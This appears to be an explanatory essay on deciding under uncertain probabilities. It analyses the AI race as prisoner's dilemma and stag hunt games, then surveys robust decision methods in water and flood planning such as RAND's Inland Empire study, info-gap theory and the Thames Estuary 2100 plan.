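Going fast is 20 points better if the rival goes slow and 40 points better if the rival goes fast. If the rival faces the same scores, it should go fast too, and both countries end up with 60 when they could have had 80. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side has a dominant option but both do worse when both take it than when neither does. If the countries choose once, at the same time, and neither can influence the other, the race argument is sound, because slowing down alone would make a country's own outcome worse.

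An early and influential model of an AI race supports more limited advice. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety takes effort, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team that wins safely gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to one whose AI turns out safe gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity.

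Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.2 in capability. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − 0.2 to the follower, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The follower is therefore tempted to overtake once *s* exceeds 0.2/*e*. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader can't go above a safety level of 20% without tempting the follower, and if enmity is 0.4, the limit is 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

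The model shows that competition makes teams cut corners on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger tends to rise with more teams and, surprisingly, with more information about how capable each team is. But going as fast as possible is never a team's best choice, because a team that wins with no safety precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which is no better than losing. A team does best by going just fast enough to stay ahead, which depends on how fast the others are going, so "go faster whatever rivals do" is not a dominance argument in this model.

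### If everyone shares the catastrophe

The prisoner's dilemma table leaves out the risk that racing kills everyone. Suppose that risk is zero if both countries go slow, 30% if one goes fast and 50% if both do, and that extinction scores 0. Multiplying each score by the chance of survival gives a different game.

| Option | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Go slow | 80 | 14 |
| Go fast | 70 | 30 |

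Going fast is still better against a fast rival, but it is now worse against a slow one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. A country should go slow if it is more than 8/13 (about 62%) confident that its rival will too.

The choice to race therefore still depends on disputed probabilities in two ways. First, racing dominates when there is no shared risk, but once the risk from a single country racing passes 20%, the winner's expected payoff falls from 100 to below the 80 it would get if neither raced, and racing no longer dominates. Second, in a stag hunt, each side must also estimate what the other will do.

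How bad it would be to lose matters at least as much. In the table, losing the race to a rival whose AI is safe is worth only 20. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be tolerable might put it at 50. With no risk of extinction, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, since going fast against a fast rival would be worth 60 and going slow 50. With the earlier 30% and 50% risks, going slow against a fast rival is worth 35 and going fast 30. Going slow is then better whatever the rival does, so a dominance argument supports slowing down.

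### If rivals respond

Even without a shared catastrophe, the race argument also fails if the rival's choice depends on ours. In the prisoner's dilemma table, suppose the rival is certain to go fast if we do, so going fast is worth 60. If the rival matches our restraint with probability *m*, going slow is worth 80*m* + 20(1 − *m*), which is more than 60 when *m* is above two thirds. Dependence this strong supports holding back, whereas in Jeffrey's disarmament example dependence supported building the dangerous technology.

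One reason a rival might respond is that the two countries will face the same choice again. Suppose each round is a new generation of models, and the rival goes slow until we go fast, then goes fast for good. Restraint is worth 80 in every round, while going fast is worth 100 once and 60 in each round after that. If there is always at least a 50% chance of another round, restraint is worth at least as much in total as going fast. As Schmidtz and Wright note, cooperating can cause the other player to cooperate when rounds repeat, but not in a single round.

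Repeated play offers little comfort to people who expect superintelligence soon, because the winner of the decisive round may never have to face the loser again. If both sides know which round is last, neither has a reason to hold back in that round, and so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it.

An agreement that each side can check doesn't depend on future rounds. Suppose inspectors catch a country that secretly goes fast with probability *v*, early enough for the other to speed up as well. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − *v*) + 60*v*, or 100 − 40*v*. Keeping the agreement is worth 80, so cheating is worth less if *v* is above 50%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that favours a halt, proposed such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the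 United States and China would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, but research that gets more out of the same chips would be harder to detect. If inspectors missed it, *v* could fall below 50%.

A rival might also respond with force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If sabotage would cut the racing country's payoff from 100 to 20, a 25% chance of it is enough to make racing against a slow rival no better than going slow. But the threat works only if rivals can see the project and are willing to risk a wider conflict. A country that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide what it is building.

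Finally, a rival may make the same choice as we do just because it reasons like us. Schwarz describes two prisoners who can't communicate, one of whom is 80% confident that the other will choose as she does. Under evidential decision theory, she should stay silent, because her silence is evidence that her partner will stay silent too. Under causal decision theory, she should confess, because her choice can't affect her partner's. In the race, suppose a country is 90% confident that its rival will make the same choice. The evidential calculation gives 74 for going slow and 64 for going fast, but causal decision theory still favors going fast. A government that went slow for this reason would be relying on evidential decision theory, which philosophers still dispute. Treaties and deterrence can give reasons for restraint under both theories.

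### If rivals really don't respond

Suppose a rival will develop AI as fast as its chips and engineers allow, whatever anyone else does. Its choice is then independent of ours, as dominance reasoning requires, so the replies about treaties, deterrence and repeated play don't apply.

This is the strongest form of the race argument, and a shared risk of extinction doesn't automatically defeat it. In the stag hunt table, going fast against a fast rival is worth 30, while going slow is worth 14. If the risk stays at 30% when only the rival races, going fast remains better unless the risk when both race exceeds about 77%. Anyone who thinks the rival would create most of the danger anyway, and that its victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, has a good case for racing.

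But that case is no longer a dominance argument, which would show that a country should race whatever its rival does. It depends on the prediction that the rival will race, and people can check that against how rivals behave. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown. This is some evidence against the claim that no competitor would ever hold back, although a company risks little by asking for a slowdown that others must join.

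The prediction also has to account for how much the rival depends on the leader's work. Even a rival determined to go fast may rely on reading the leader's published research, training on its models' outputs or stealing the models themselves. In that case, when the leader speeds up, it speeds up the rival too. Someone who says that a rival stays close behind mainly by copying can't also treat the rival's pace as fixed.

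Even if a rival's pace is fixed, the argument only justifies going fast enough to win. A country with a year's lead could spend several months of it on safety and still finish first. To decide how many months, it would need to know how large its lead is and how much each month of safety work reduces the risk.

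## How climate and water planners test a strategy without agreed probabilities

Water engineers often have to make decisions without knowing important probabilities. A reservoir or a recycling plant may run for fifty years, and nobody can say how likely it is that rainfall will drop by a fifth in that time. Since about 2000, planners have developed several methods for such decisions. These methods usually aim to show that a plan is acceptable over a wide range of conditions, and they seldom establish the stronger claim that it is best at every probability.

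The best-known method is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It starts from a plan and looks for futures in which the plan would fail, whereas traditional planning starts from a forecast and looks for the plan that does best if the forecast is right. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of the method, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) trace it to planners' older habits of writing detailed stories about possible futures and listing the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they turned out false. A computer can generate thousands of such stories, while people writing them by hand can manage two or three.

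### Searching for failures

The decision-makers first list their options, the quantities they are unsure of, and the measures by which they will judge success. They also need at least one computer model that calculates how each option would perform. They agree on a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity, which is much easier than agreeing on how likely each value is. A "future" is a combination of values, one from each range.

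The computer runs every option through many futures. In an early study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, with subsidies for energy-saving technology, or with both. They had far too many combinations to try them all, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and held the others at their averages.

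The next step is scenario discovery, a statistical search for simple conditions that describe the futures in which a plan fails. Suppose a town's water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The search might turn up 180 futures in which rainfall drops by more than 15% and the population grows quickly, and the plan might fail in 150 of those. Analysts grade such a description with two fractions:

coverage = failures that fit the description / all failures = 150/200 = 75%

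density = failures that fit the description / all futures that fit it = 150/180 ≈ 83%

A description with low coverage misses many of the failures, while one with low density includes many futures in which the plan works. Raising one measure usually lowers the other. The town could ignore population and select every future in which rainfall drops by more than 5%. That might catch 190 of the 200 failures, for a coverage of 95%, but if 450 futures fit the description, the density is only 42%. A common algorithm for finding descriptions, the patient rule induction method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice off the edge of one variable's range, choosing the cuts that raise the density most. The analyst decides where to stop. Descriptions with only a few conditions are better because managers have to discuss them.

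Once planners know where a plan fails, they can design a better one and test it in the same futures. Since those futures are only a sample, the analysts also look for counterexamples among the combinations they haven't tried.

Lempert and his colleagues have written that the method "does not determine the best strategy". It reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs and leaves the choice to the decision-makers. They often need probabilities at this point, but in a more manageable form. Suppose the town could buy an upgrade that saves $900 million in the dry, fast-growing futures and wastes $100 million in all the others. By the break-even formula, the upgrade is worth buying if the chance of a dry, fast-growing future is above 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. Two officials who put that chance at 20% and 70% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates favor buying. Robalino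 and Lempert similarly found that adding subsidies to the tax was the better policy when two things were both at least moderately likely: severe damage from climate change, and an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale. That is a claim about a range of probabilities, the third of the four claims set out at the start.

### The Inland Empire's water plan

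RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes a complete application, which Lempert and David Groves wrote up for a journal in 2010. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency serves a fast-growing region of Southern California. In 2005 it got slightly more than half its water from a local groundwater basin, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. It planned to use 75% more groundwater by 2025 and more than six times as much recycled water. According to Uncertain Futures' online summary of the study, *(Groves et al., 2008)*, the agency designed this plan to keep the chance of a shortage below 7% over 25 years. But that calculation assumed the future climate would be like the past.

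RAND's researchers held four workshops with the agency and built a month-by-month model of its water supply and demand from 2005 to 2040. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined 21 climate models to project the weather. They projected that summers would be between 0.1 and 2 degrees Celsius warmer by 2030, and that winter rain and snow could rise by about 10% but were more likely to fall, by as much as 20%. The RAND team also varied how much rain would soak into the groundwater basin, how badly climate change would affect imports, how much water new development would need, whether recycling would expand on schedule, and what imports and efficiency programmes would cost.

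The team judged each plan by its total cost over 35 years in present value, which gives less weight to later costs. The total included the cost of supplying water and of any shortages, which the team priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports. A plan failed in a given future if its total cost exceeded $3.75 billion. That limit was within 20% of what the existing plan would cost if all the agency's assumptions held.

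The existing plan did well if the climate stayed the same or grew wetter. The team then tested it in 200 futures in which rain and snow declined, and it failed in nearly 120. In one of these, costs reached $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion from shortages. Using scenario discovery, the team found that high costs were likely only when a large drop in precipitation coincided with both a large effect of climate change on imports and less water soaking into the basin.

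The researchers compared the existing plan with eight alternatives. Four of these made extra investments immediately and never changed course. The other four were adaptive strategies, which specify in advance what later evidence would lead managers to change course. Under these strategies, managers would monitor the average margin between supply and demand over five years. If it fell below a set level, they would invest in efficiency and capture more storm water.

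Adding this rule to the existing plan, with no new investment at the start, cut the failures from about 120 to 30. The resulting plan did better than two of the fixed plans with more initial investment. Making every improvement at the start removed almost all the failures. MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a briefing on the method, reports that adaptive plans always failed in fewer futures than their fixed versions. One such plan in the briefing, which combined early expansion of groundwater storage and recycling with later monitoring for shortages, eliminated more than 80% of the high-cost outcomes.

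The agency learned that it could put off a good deal of spending if it committed to monitoring the right number, but that it had little financial reason to wait. It expected many local sources to be cheaper than imports in future, so investing early would lower its costs as well as its risks. The managers might still prefer to go slower, because doing everything at once would take staff time and political goodwill, neither of which was included in the model's costs. The agency used the results to defend its current plan to its partners and to argue for going further. The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies the region's imported water, has used similar methods since its 2010 plan. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a test, finished in early 2020, of the district's 2015 plan.

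### What 120 failures in 200 futures means

The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures, but that 60% failure rate depends on which futures the researchers chose, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail. They chose futures to cover the ranges efficiently, without trying to match how likely each one was, and they left out every future in which precipitation rose. If they had added 200 wetter futures and the plan had worked in all of them, the failure rate would have dropped to 30% without any change in the plan or the climate.

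A finding that a plan is robust applies only to the futures the analysts tested, the model they used and the standard they judged by. These limits can favour some plans over others. Uncertain Futures reports that the agency's plan could also go wrong if the climate turns wetter and recycling works well, because the agency would then have paid for more water than it needs. The plan with every improvement came out best across 200 drying futures, but that comparison could not detect this kind of failure because it excluded the futures most likely to make the plan wasteful.

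Factors the analysts never vary can matter as much. MEDIATION summarises a study by Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme of a 25-year water plan for a dry part of eastern England. They found the plan robust to the climate uncertainties they examined, mostly because its designers had already used one of the drier climate models. But they did not consider leaks, worn-out boreholes or the loss of groundwater to pollution. Their finding is good evidence about the climate threat, but it doesn't show whether the plan would survive a polluted aquifer.

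Success in 200 tested futures makes it more credible that a plan always meets the standard, but a finite number of tests usually can't prove this across a whole range of futures. A single failure disproves it. In the earlier example of going now or pausing, checking the two ends of the range of probabilities was enough because the difference in expected value between the two options followed a straight line. A water model's output may not. A plan might cope with steady rain and with a long drought that triggers emergency measures, but fail in a moderately dry future that never triggers them.

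### Four measures and four winners

Analysts also have to decide how to judge a plan by its results in many futures. Suppose a town is choosing among four water plans and tests each one with five levels of rainfall. The scores are net benefits in millions of dollars a year.

| Plan | Rain up 10% | No change | Down 10% | Down 20% | Down 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 80 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
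| Recycling plant | 30 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Import contract | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Mixed supply | 60 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 40 |

The reservoir depends on local rain. The recycling plant is worthwhile unless the town gets so much rain that it hardly needs the plant. The import contract brings the same benefit whatever the weather, and the mixed supply combines several sources on a small scale. None of the four options dominates another.

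The worst-case measure is a plan's lowest score in any future. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the score of the best listed plan in that future, and its greatest regret is the largest of these gaps. For example, if rainfall rises by 10%, the recycling plant scores 30 and the reservoir, the best plan in that future, scores 80, so the plant's regret is 50.

Other measures start from a standard, which here is a benefit of at least 50. Choosing a plan because it meets a set standard, rather than because it is the best, is called satisficing. One satisficing measure is the share of futures in which a plan meets the standard. Another comes from info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. The analyst starts from a best guess about the future and asks how wrong it can be before the plan might fall below the standard. If *f*(*x*, *s*) is the score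 of plan *x* in future *s*, and *r* is the standard, then

info-gap radius of *x* = the largest *h* such that *f*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *r* for every *s* within a distance *h* of the best guess

If the town's best guess is that rainfall won't change, and we measure distance in steps of 10 percentage points, the results are these:

| Plan | Worst case | Greatest regret | Futures scoring at least 50 | Info-gap radius |
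|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 5 | 50 | 3 of 5 | 10 points |
| Recycling plant | 30 | 50 | 4 of 5 | 0 points |
| Import contract | 45 | 35 | 0 of 5 | Fails at the best guess |
| Mixed supply | 40 | 20 | 2 of 5 | 0 points |

Each measure ranks a different plan first. The import contract has the best worst case, the mixed supply has the smallest maximum regret, the recycling plant meets the standard most often, and the reservoir tolerates the largest forecast error. An advocate of any of the four plans could correctly call it the most robust by one accepted definition.

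The choice of standard matters as much as the choice of measure. If the town lowers its standard from 50 to 45, the import contract passes in every future instead of failing in all of them.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains such disagreements by breaking the calculation into three steps. The analyst first decides what to record in each future, such as the plan's score, its regret, or whether it passed. The next step is to decide which futures to count, which may be all of them or only the worst. Finally, the analyst combines the results into one number, often by averaging. The worst-case measure and the greatest regret are both cautious because they count a single future for each plan, but the first records the plan's score and the second records its regret. McPhail and colleagues treat the choice of which futures to count as a matter of the decision-maker's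 risk aversion.

All four measures agree whenever one plan dominates another. If plan A scores at least as high as plan B in every future, then A's worst case is at least as good, its greatest regret is no larger, it meets the standard at least as often, and its radius is at least as large. The measures can therefore disagree only when each plan does better in some futures, which is also when planners need help choosing. Some other measures can rank a dominated plan higher. McPhail and colleagues list several that reward steadiness, such as low variance across futures. A plan that scored 10 in every future would have no variance, so by that measure alone it would beat a plan whose scores ranged from 60 to 90.

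### Disagreement in real plans

The measures disagree about real water systems too, not only in the invented table, where disagreement is easy to produce. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) tested several definitions on the water supply of the Research Triangle, a group of growing cities in North Carolina. Plans for a system like this have to settle details such as how high the risk of a shortage should be before a utility restricts its customers' water use, a question that *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) raises. The 2015 paper found that the analyst's choices, including the robustness measure and the methods for generating options and sampling futures, led to "substantially different" plans.

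That comparison, which McPhail and colleagues describe in more detail, covered two measures based on regret and two based on satisficing. The two regret measures tended to agree, which suggests that what an analyst records in each future can matter more than the exact formula. Herman and colleagues recommend searching for options by computer instead of writing a short list in advance. They also recommend a satisficing measure that combines several standards, set with help from the people affected. A utility might require that a plan be reliable and keep debt under control.

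Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti studied Lake Como in Italy, whose operators must prevent floods on the shore while storing water for users downstream. They compared five classic decision rules, including the worst case, the greatest regret and an average that gives every future equal weight. According to McPhail and colleagues, Giuliani and Castelletti concluded that a measure that doesn't fit the decision-maker's preferences can lead people to underestimate how well the system will perform. McPhail and colleagues then examined rankings for Lake Como and two other cases, the water supply of Adelaide in Australia and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine.

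The measures sometimes agree. In 2007 Lempert and Myles Collins compared a strategy that maximised expected value, a precautionary strategy and a robust strategy based on regret, and got similar results from all three. When this happens, a planner can report that the recommendation doesn't depend on the choice of rule, which is a stronger finding than a high score on any one rule. When the measures conflict, an opponent learns very little from a planner who calls a plan "robust" without naming the measure and the standard.

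### Info-gap and the best guess

Info-gap theory has drawn a more basic objection than the others. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has argued for years that it is unsuited to severe uncertainty, which its supporters say it is meant for. If analysts know very little, their best guess may be badly wrong, but the info-gap radius depends only on outcomes near that guess, up to the first distance at which the plan can fail. Sniedovich regards the method as a worst-case analysis of a small neighbourhood around the guess, and sees no reason to expect the truth to lie there.

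The town's reservoir has the largest radius, 10 points, because it meets the standard if rainfall rises or falls by 10%. If rainfall falls by 30%, its benefit drops to 5, but the radius would still be 10 points if that 5 were a loss of a billion dollars. If the best guess were a 20% fall in rainfall, the reservoir would already fail the standard at that guess, while the recycling plant would have a radius of at least 10 points. So two people who disagree about the best guess may get opposite advice from the same method, which is the kind of dispute that robustness was supposed to avoid.

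Ben-Haim replies that an info-gap analyst considers larger and larger errors in the guess without setting a limit in advance. An ordinary worst-case analysis requires the analyst to specify the worst case, which nobody knows under severe uncertainty. Info-gap also doesn't assume that the guess is accurate. The analyst starts with the best available model and calculates how much error a decision could tolerate. Ben-Haim also advises analysts to calculate the radius for many different standards, to see how much protection against error they give up by asking for a better outcome.

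This is a good answer to anyone who thinks info-gap assumes that errors are small. It doesn't fully answer Sniedovich, because allowing unlimited errors makes no difference to a calculation that stops at the first failure. Varying the standard helps more, because an analyst who tried several would notice the reservoir's weakness. With a standard of 40, the import contract and the mixed supply pass at every level of rainfall in the table, while the reservoir still fails after a 20% drop. But someone with no defensible best guess still has nowhere to start measuring from. Info-gap suits an engineer with a decent but imperfect model better than it suits people whose estimates range from under 1% to 50%.

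### Whether robustness is a good reason to choose a plan

Besides exploring futures, planners who use these methods often recommend "robust satisficing", which means choosing the option that meets the standard across the widest range of futures or probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this principle is sound. Its defenders can't yet point to a record of success, because the methods are recent and their results will take decades to arrive, so any convincing case for it has to be theoretical.

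The main argument for this approach is that a policy that is best under one estimate of the probabilities could be disastrous under another that fits the evidence equally well. The philosopher John Broome advises people who face climate change to make their best estimates of the probabilities and then maximise expected value. However, it seems unwise to rely entirely on one estimate when a slightly less ambitious policy would do reasonably well under all of them.

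Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the same complaint applies to the rules for choosing with a set of probability assignments. E-admissibility permits any option that is best under a single assignment, even if it is terrible under all the others. The worst-case rule ranks options only by their lowest expected value across the set. Suppose two carbon taxes do equally well under the most extreme assignments, and one of them does much better under all the moderate ones. That tax is more robust in the ordinary sense, but the worst-case rule treats the two as equal. Requiring all the assignments to support a policy would fail in the opposite way, since a single assignment could then block every policy.

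These complaints share the idea that a large part of the committee should count for more than a small part, but then somebody has to say how large each part is. If the evidence leaves open every probability of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, one natural approach is to give them all equal weight. But if those weights express how likely each figure is to be right, the figures average to a single probability of 15%. That is above the break-even probability of about 14.3% in the earlier example, so the pause would win by half a point. The committee would have stopped disagreeing only because someone had assigned a precise probability, which the planners said the evidence could not support.

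The link is even closer when analysts count futures. As Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta state in a classic 1972 paper on robustness in operations research, counting acceptable outcomes is the same as maximising expected value if every outcome is equally likely and has a value of 1 when it is acceptable and 0 when it isn't. The recycling plant's 4 out of 5 is then an expected value of 0.8. The equal weights may be hard to defend. Suppose the analysts split the wet future into four versions with different import prices, and each plan passes or fails in all four as it did before. The recycling plant now passes in four of eight futures and the reservoir in six, so the reservoir wins, even though the analysts have only described the wet future in more detail.

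Mogensen and Thorstad offer planners a reply to the charge that their weights are really probabilities. Weights are probabilities only if they are spread over rival possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is incomplete, no precise probability is the correct one, and that a reasonable person's opinion should be as imprecise as the evidence. On that view, the different probability assignments planners consider aren't rivals for the truth, and a measure of how many of them favor a policy isn't a probability. This position is coherent, but planners often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also can't help someone who counts futures, as the Inland Empire study did, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad say that the charge is harder to evade in this case. That seems right,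 and it means that anyone who recommends a plan because it passes in most futures should be ready to explain why those futures deserve equal weight.

The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, had in mind someone who examines options one after another and stops at the first acceptable one, because looking further takes time and effort. Robust Decision Making compares plans side by side, so this reason for accepting a plan that is merely good enough doesn't apply to the final choice. Read carelessly, robust satisficing might even permit a climate policy with higher emissions and higher costs than another in every future, as long as it met the standard in enough of them. Planners can avoid this by treating the standard as a minimum and choosing among the plans that meet it on other grounds.

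Mogensen and Thorstad draw a better argument for robust satisficing from voting theory. They treat each probability in the set as a voter. Under an older rule, Starr's domain criterion, each votes only for the option it ranks first. If a carbon tax gets 40% of the votes and a mixture of tax and subsidy gets 60%, adding a second mixture with a slightly larger subsidy may split the 60% evenly, and the tax then wins with 40%. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter supports every option that is good enough. Most voters who approve of one mixture would also approve of the other, so adding the second doesn't reduce support for the first.

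This argument works only if the standard is fixed. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as having low regret, and a plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish later for turning down a better alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is better, especially when the danger is a global catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but people would still call the result a catastrophe.

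Approval voting is better than voting for a single favourite, but Mogensen and Thorstad accept that some other method might be better still and need no standard. They consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing. One such method compares each pair of options by majority vote. If each of the town's five futures counted as one vote, the reservoir would win, because it beats each of its rivals in three of them. The result would not reflect how little the reservoir provides when rainfall drops by 30%.

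## Options and outcomes left out of the comparison

The claim that a strategy is "best at every probability" of catastrophe means only that it is best among the options compared. An option left out of the comparison might be better.

### Adding one row to the table

The earlier example had only two options, going now or pausing for five years. Suppose a third option is to build the system, test it before release, and pause only if it fails.

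| Option | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | 0 |
| Five-year pause | 90 | 60 |
| Build, test, and pause only if tests fail | 98 | 55 |

These scores are consistent with tests that sometimes make mistakes. If alignment is easy, a false alarm causes an unnecessary pause, which lowers the score by 10 points, so a false alarm rate of 20% lowers the average score from 100 to 98. If alignment is hard, a missed failure leads to extinction, which scores 0, so missing one failure in twelve lowers the average score from 60, the value of pausing, to 55.

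With two options, the best choice switched once, when the chance that alignment is hard reached 14.3%. With testing added, the break-even formula gives two switches. Going now is best below 2/(2 + 55), or about 3.5%, testing is best from there to 8/(8 + 5), or about 61.5%, and the pause is best above that. Testing's lead is largest, at 6.1 points, when the chance is 14.3%, where the two original options tie.

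If the only options are to go now or pause, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should go now, and someone who puts it at 50% should pause. If testing is also an option, both should test. Their disagreement about what to do came as much from the missing option as from their different probabilities.

Adding options to the comparison leaves some conclusions unchanged. The pause is still better than going now when the probability of catastrophe is above 14.3%, and an option that is dominated by another stays dominated. But to show that an option is best, an advocate has to compare it with everything else the decision-maker could do. "A pause" and "acceleration" each cover many options, which differ in who slows down, for how long and under what conditions. Bostrom, for example, begins his case for superintelligence with a choice between two options and then moves to a choice of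 launch date.

### When an option nobody picks changes the choice

Under some rules, a new option can change the choice between two old ones without being chosen itself. For example, a planner who minimises the greatest regret may choose *a* over *b*, then switch to *b* after discovering a third option, *c*.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Greatest regret without *c* | Greatest regret with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
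| *a* | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| *b* | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| *c* | 0 | 12 | | 10 |

Without *c*, the planner could miss out on 5 points by choosing *a* and 6 by choosing *b*, so the rule favours *a*. Adding *c* raises the best score in state 2 from 5 to 12. The planner could then miss out on 12 points by choosing *a* but only 7 by choosing *b*, so the rule favours *b*.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If *b* is the right choice from a long list, it should still be the right choice after someone removes an option that nobody was going to choose. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 against the regret rule, which Savage had proposed in 1951. Whoever writes the list can influence the result. Adding an extreme option that does very well in one state and terribly in the others might be an effective way to do this, but adding a dominated option can't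 change the result, because it never raises the best score in any state.

Savage had a good reason for wanting the regret rule. He objected that someone who follows the worst-case rule might ignore even "extensive" information, as Sadler (2015) explains in *Minimax and the value of information*. In the AI example, suppose a perfect test would reveal whether alignment is easy or hard but lower the outcome by 1 point, so that running it leads to 99 if alignment is easy and 59 if it is hard. Someone following the worst-case rule would reject the test, because the pause guarantees 60. Under the regret rule they would run it, since its greatest regret is 1 point, compared with 10 for the pause and 60 for going now. But Sadler also reports that Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that the regret rule has the same flaw, so this advantage over the worst-case rule is not guaranteed.

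Another defence is that a new option can carry information about the old ones. In a well-known example from the 1950s, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner who orders salmon at an unfamiliar restaurant but switches to steak on learning that it also serves snails and frogs' legs, which suggest a skilled cook. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* describes research suggesting that animals' apparently irrational choices may likewise be sensible responses to what else is available. This defence justifies the diner's switch but not the regret rule here. If *c* gave the planner any information about *a* or *b*, their scores would change, and in the table they stay the same.

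A better defence is that *c* is a real opportunity, and a planner who must answer for missed opportunities has reason to care about it. This defence works only if *c* was actually available, so people who use regret to compare AI strategies should be especially strict about which options they list.

### Waiting in order to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that comparing options by their average outcomes can undervalue those that keep later choices open. Arrow and Fisher considered a developer who wants to build on a natural area. Building is much harder to undo than waiting, so if planners expect to learn more about what the land is worth untouched, waiting may be better even when building now looks better on average than preserving the land forever. This holds even if the planners aren't averse to risk.

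For example, suppose the chance that alignment is hard is 10%, going now is worth 90 points, and committing to the five-year pause is worth 87. Now suppose waiting a year lowers the value of the outcome by 2 points whether alignment is easy or hard, and reveals for certain which it is. The planner can then go ahead if alignment is easy, which is worth 98 points, or continue the pause if it is hard, which is worth 58. Waiting a year is therefore worth 94 points on average.

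The benefit of waiting comes entirely from what the planner learns during the year. If the planner learns nothing, the chance is still 10% at the end of the year, and going ahead is worth only 88.

Learning also has no value if it can't change the choice. In the earlier experiment, a result three times as likely if alignment is hard would raise a 1% estimate to about 3%. That is still well below the 14.3% at which the pause becomes better than going now, so someone choosing between those two would have no reason to wait for the result. A pause might also teach little because the most useful evidence comes from studying more capable systems, which the pause prevents anyone from building. Waiting can also remove options, since a company that waits may lose the lead that would have let it spend time on safety later.

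An advocate who says that a pause "keeps our options open" should say what evidence they expect, when they expect it, and which result would lead them to end the pause.

### Planning for later decisions on the Thames

Water planners have turned this idea into a method. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a 2013 paper by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, describes it using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as a case. The planners first work out the conditions under which each possible action would stop meeting its standard. They then draw the actions as lines on a kind of metro map, with stations where they can switch from an action that no longer meets its standard to another. The map shows which early choices lead to dead ends. The planners pick a first action, decide what to monitor, and set triggers, the readings at which they must start preparing the next action.

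A trigger has to allow for lead time, the time it takes to put the next action in place. Suppose a sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, the sea is rising 1 centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 25 years to plan and build. Work must start when the sea has risen 35 centimetres. If the rise speeds up to 1.5 centimetres a year, work must start at 22.5 centimetres, so planners need to watch how fast the sea is rising as well as how far it has risen.

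England's Environment Agency had already planned London's flood defences in this way. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, covers the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that has protected the city from storm surges since 1982. The agency expected the water to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but checked that the plan could be adapted to a rise of 2.7 metres. It left open whether London would need a new barrier, and planned to maintain and improve the existing defences until 2034, raise many of them over the following 15 years, and make the largest changes after 2050. Meanwhile, it would monitor ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the walls, and ask local councils to reserve riverside land so that later works would still be possible.

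The first full update, in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency also said it would need to choose its end-of-century approach by 2040 to have it in place by 2070.

Even a good indicator can mislead. The agency wants to close the barrier no more than about 50 times a year, because more frequent closures would leave too little time for maintenance. In the winter of 2013–14 it closed the barrier 50 times, but 41 of those were to make room for river water after exceptional rain. If the number of closures had been the only trigger, one wet winter could have started planning for a new barrier.

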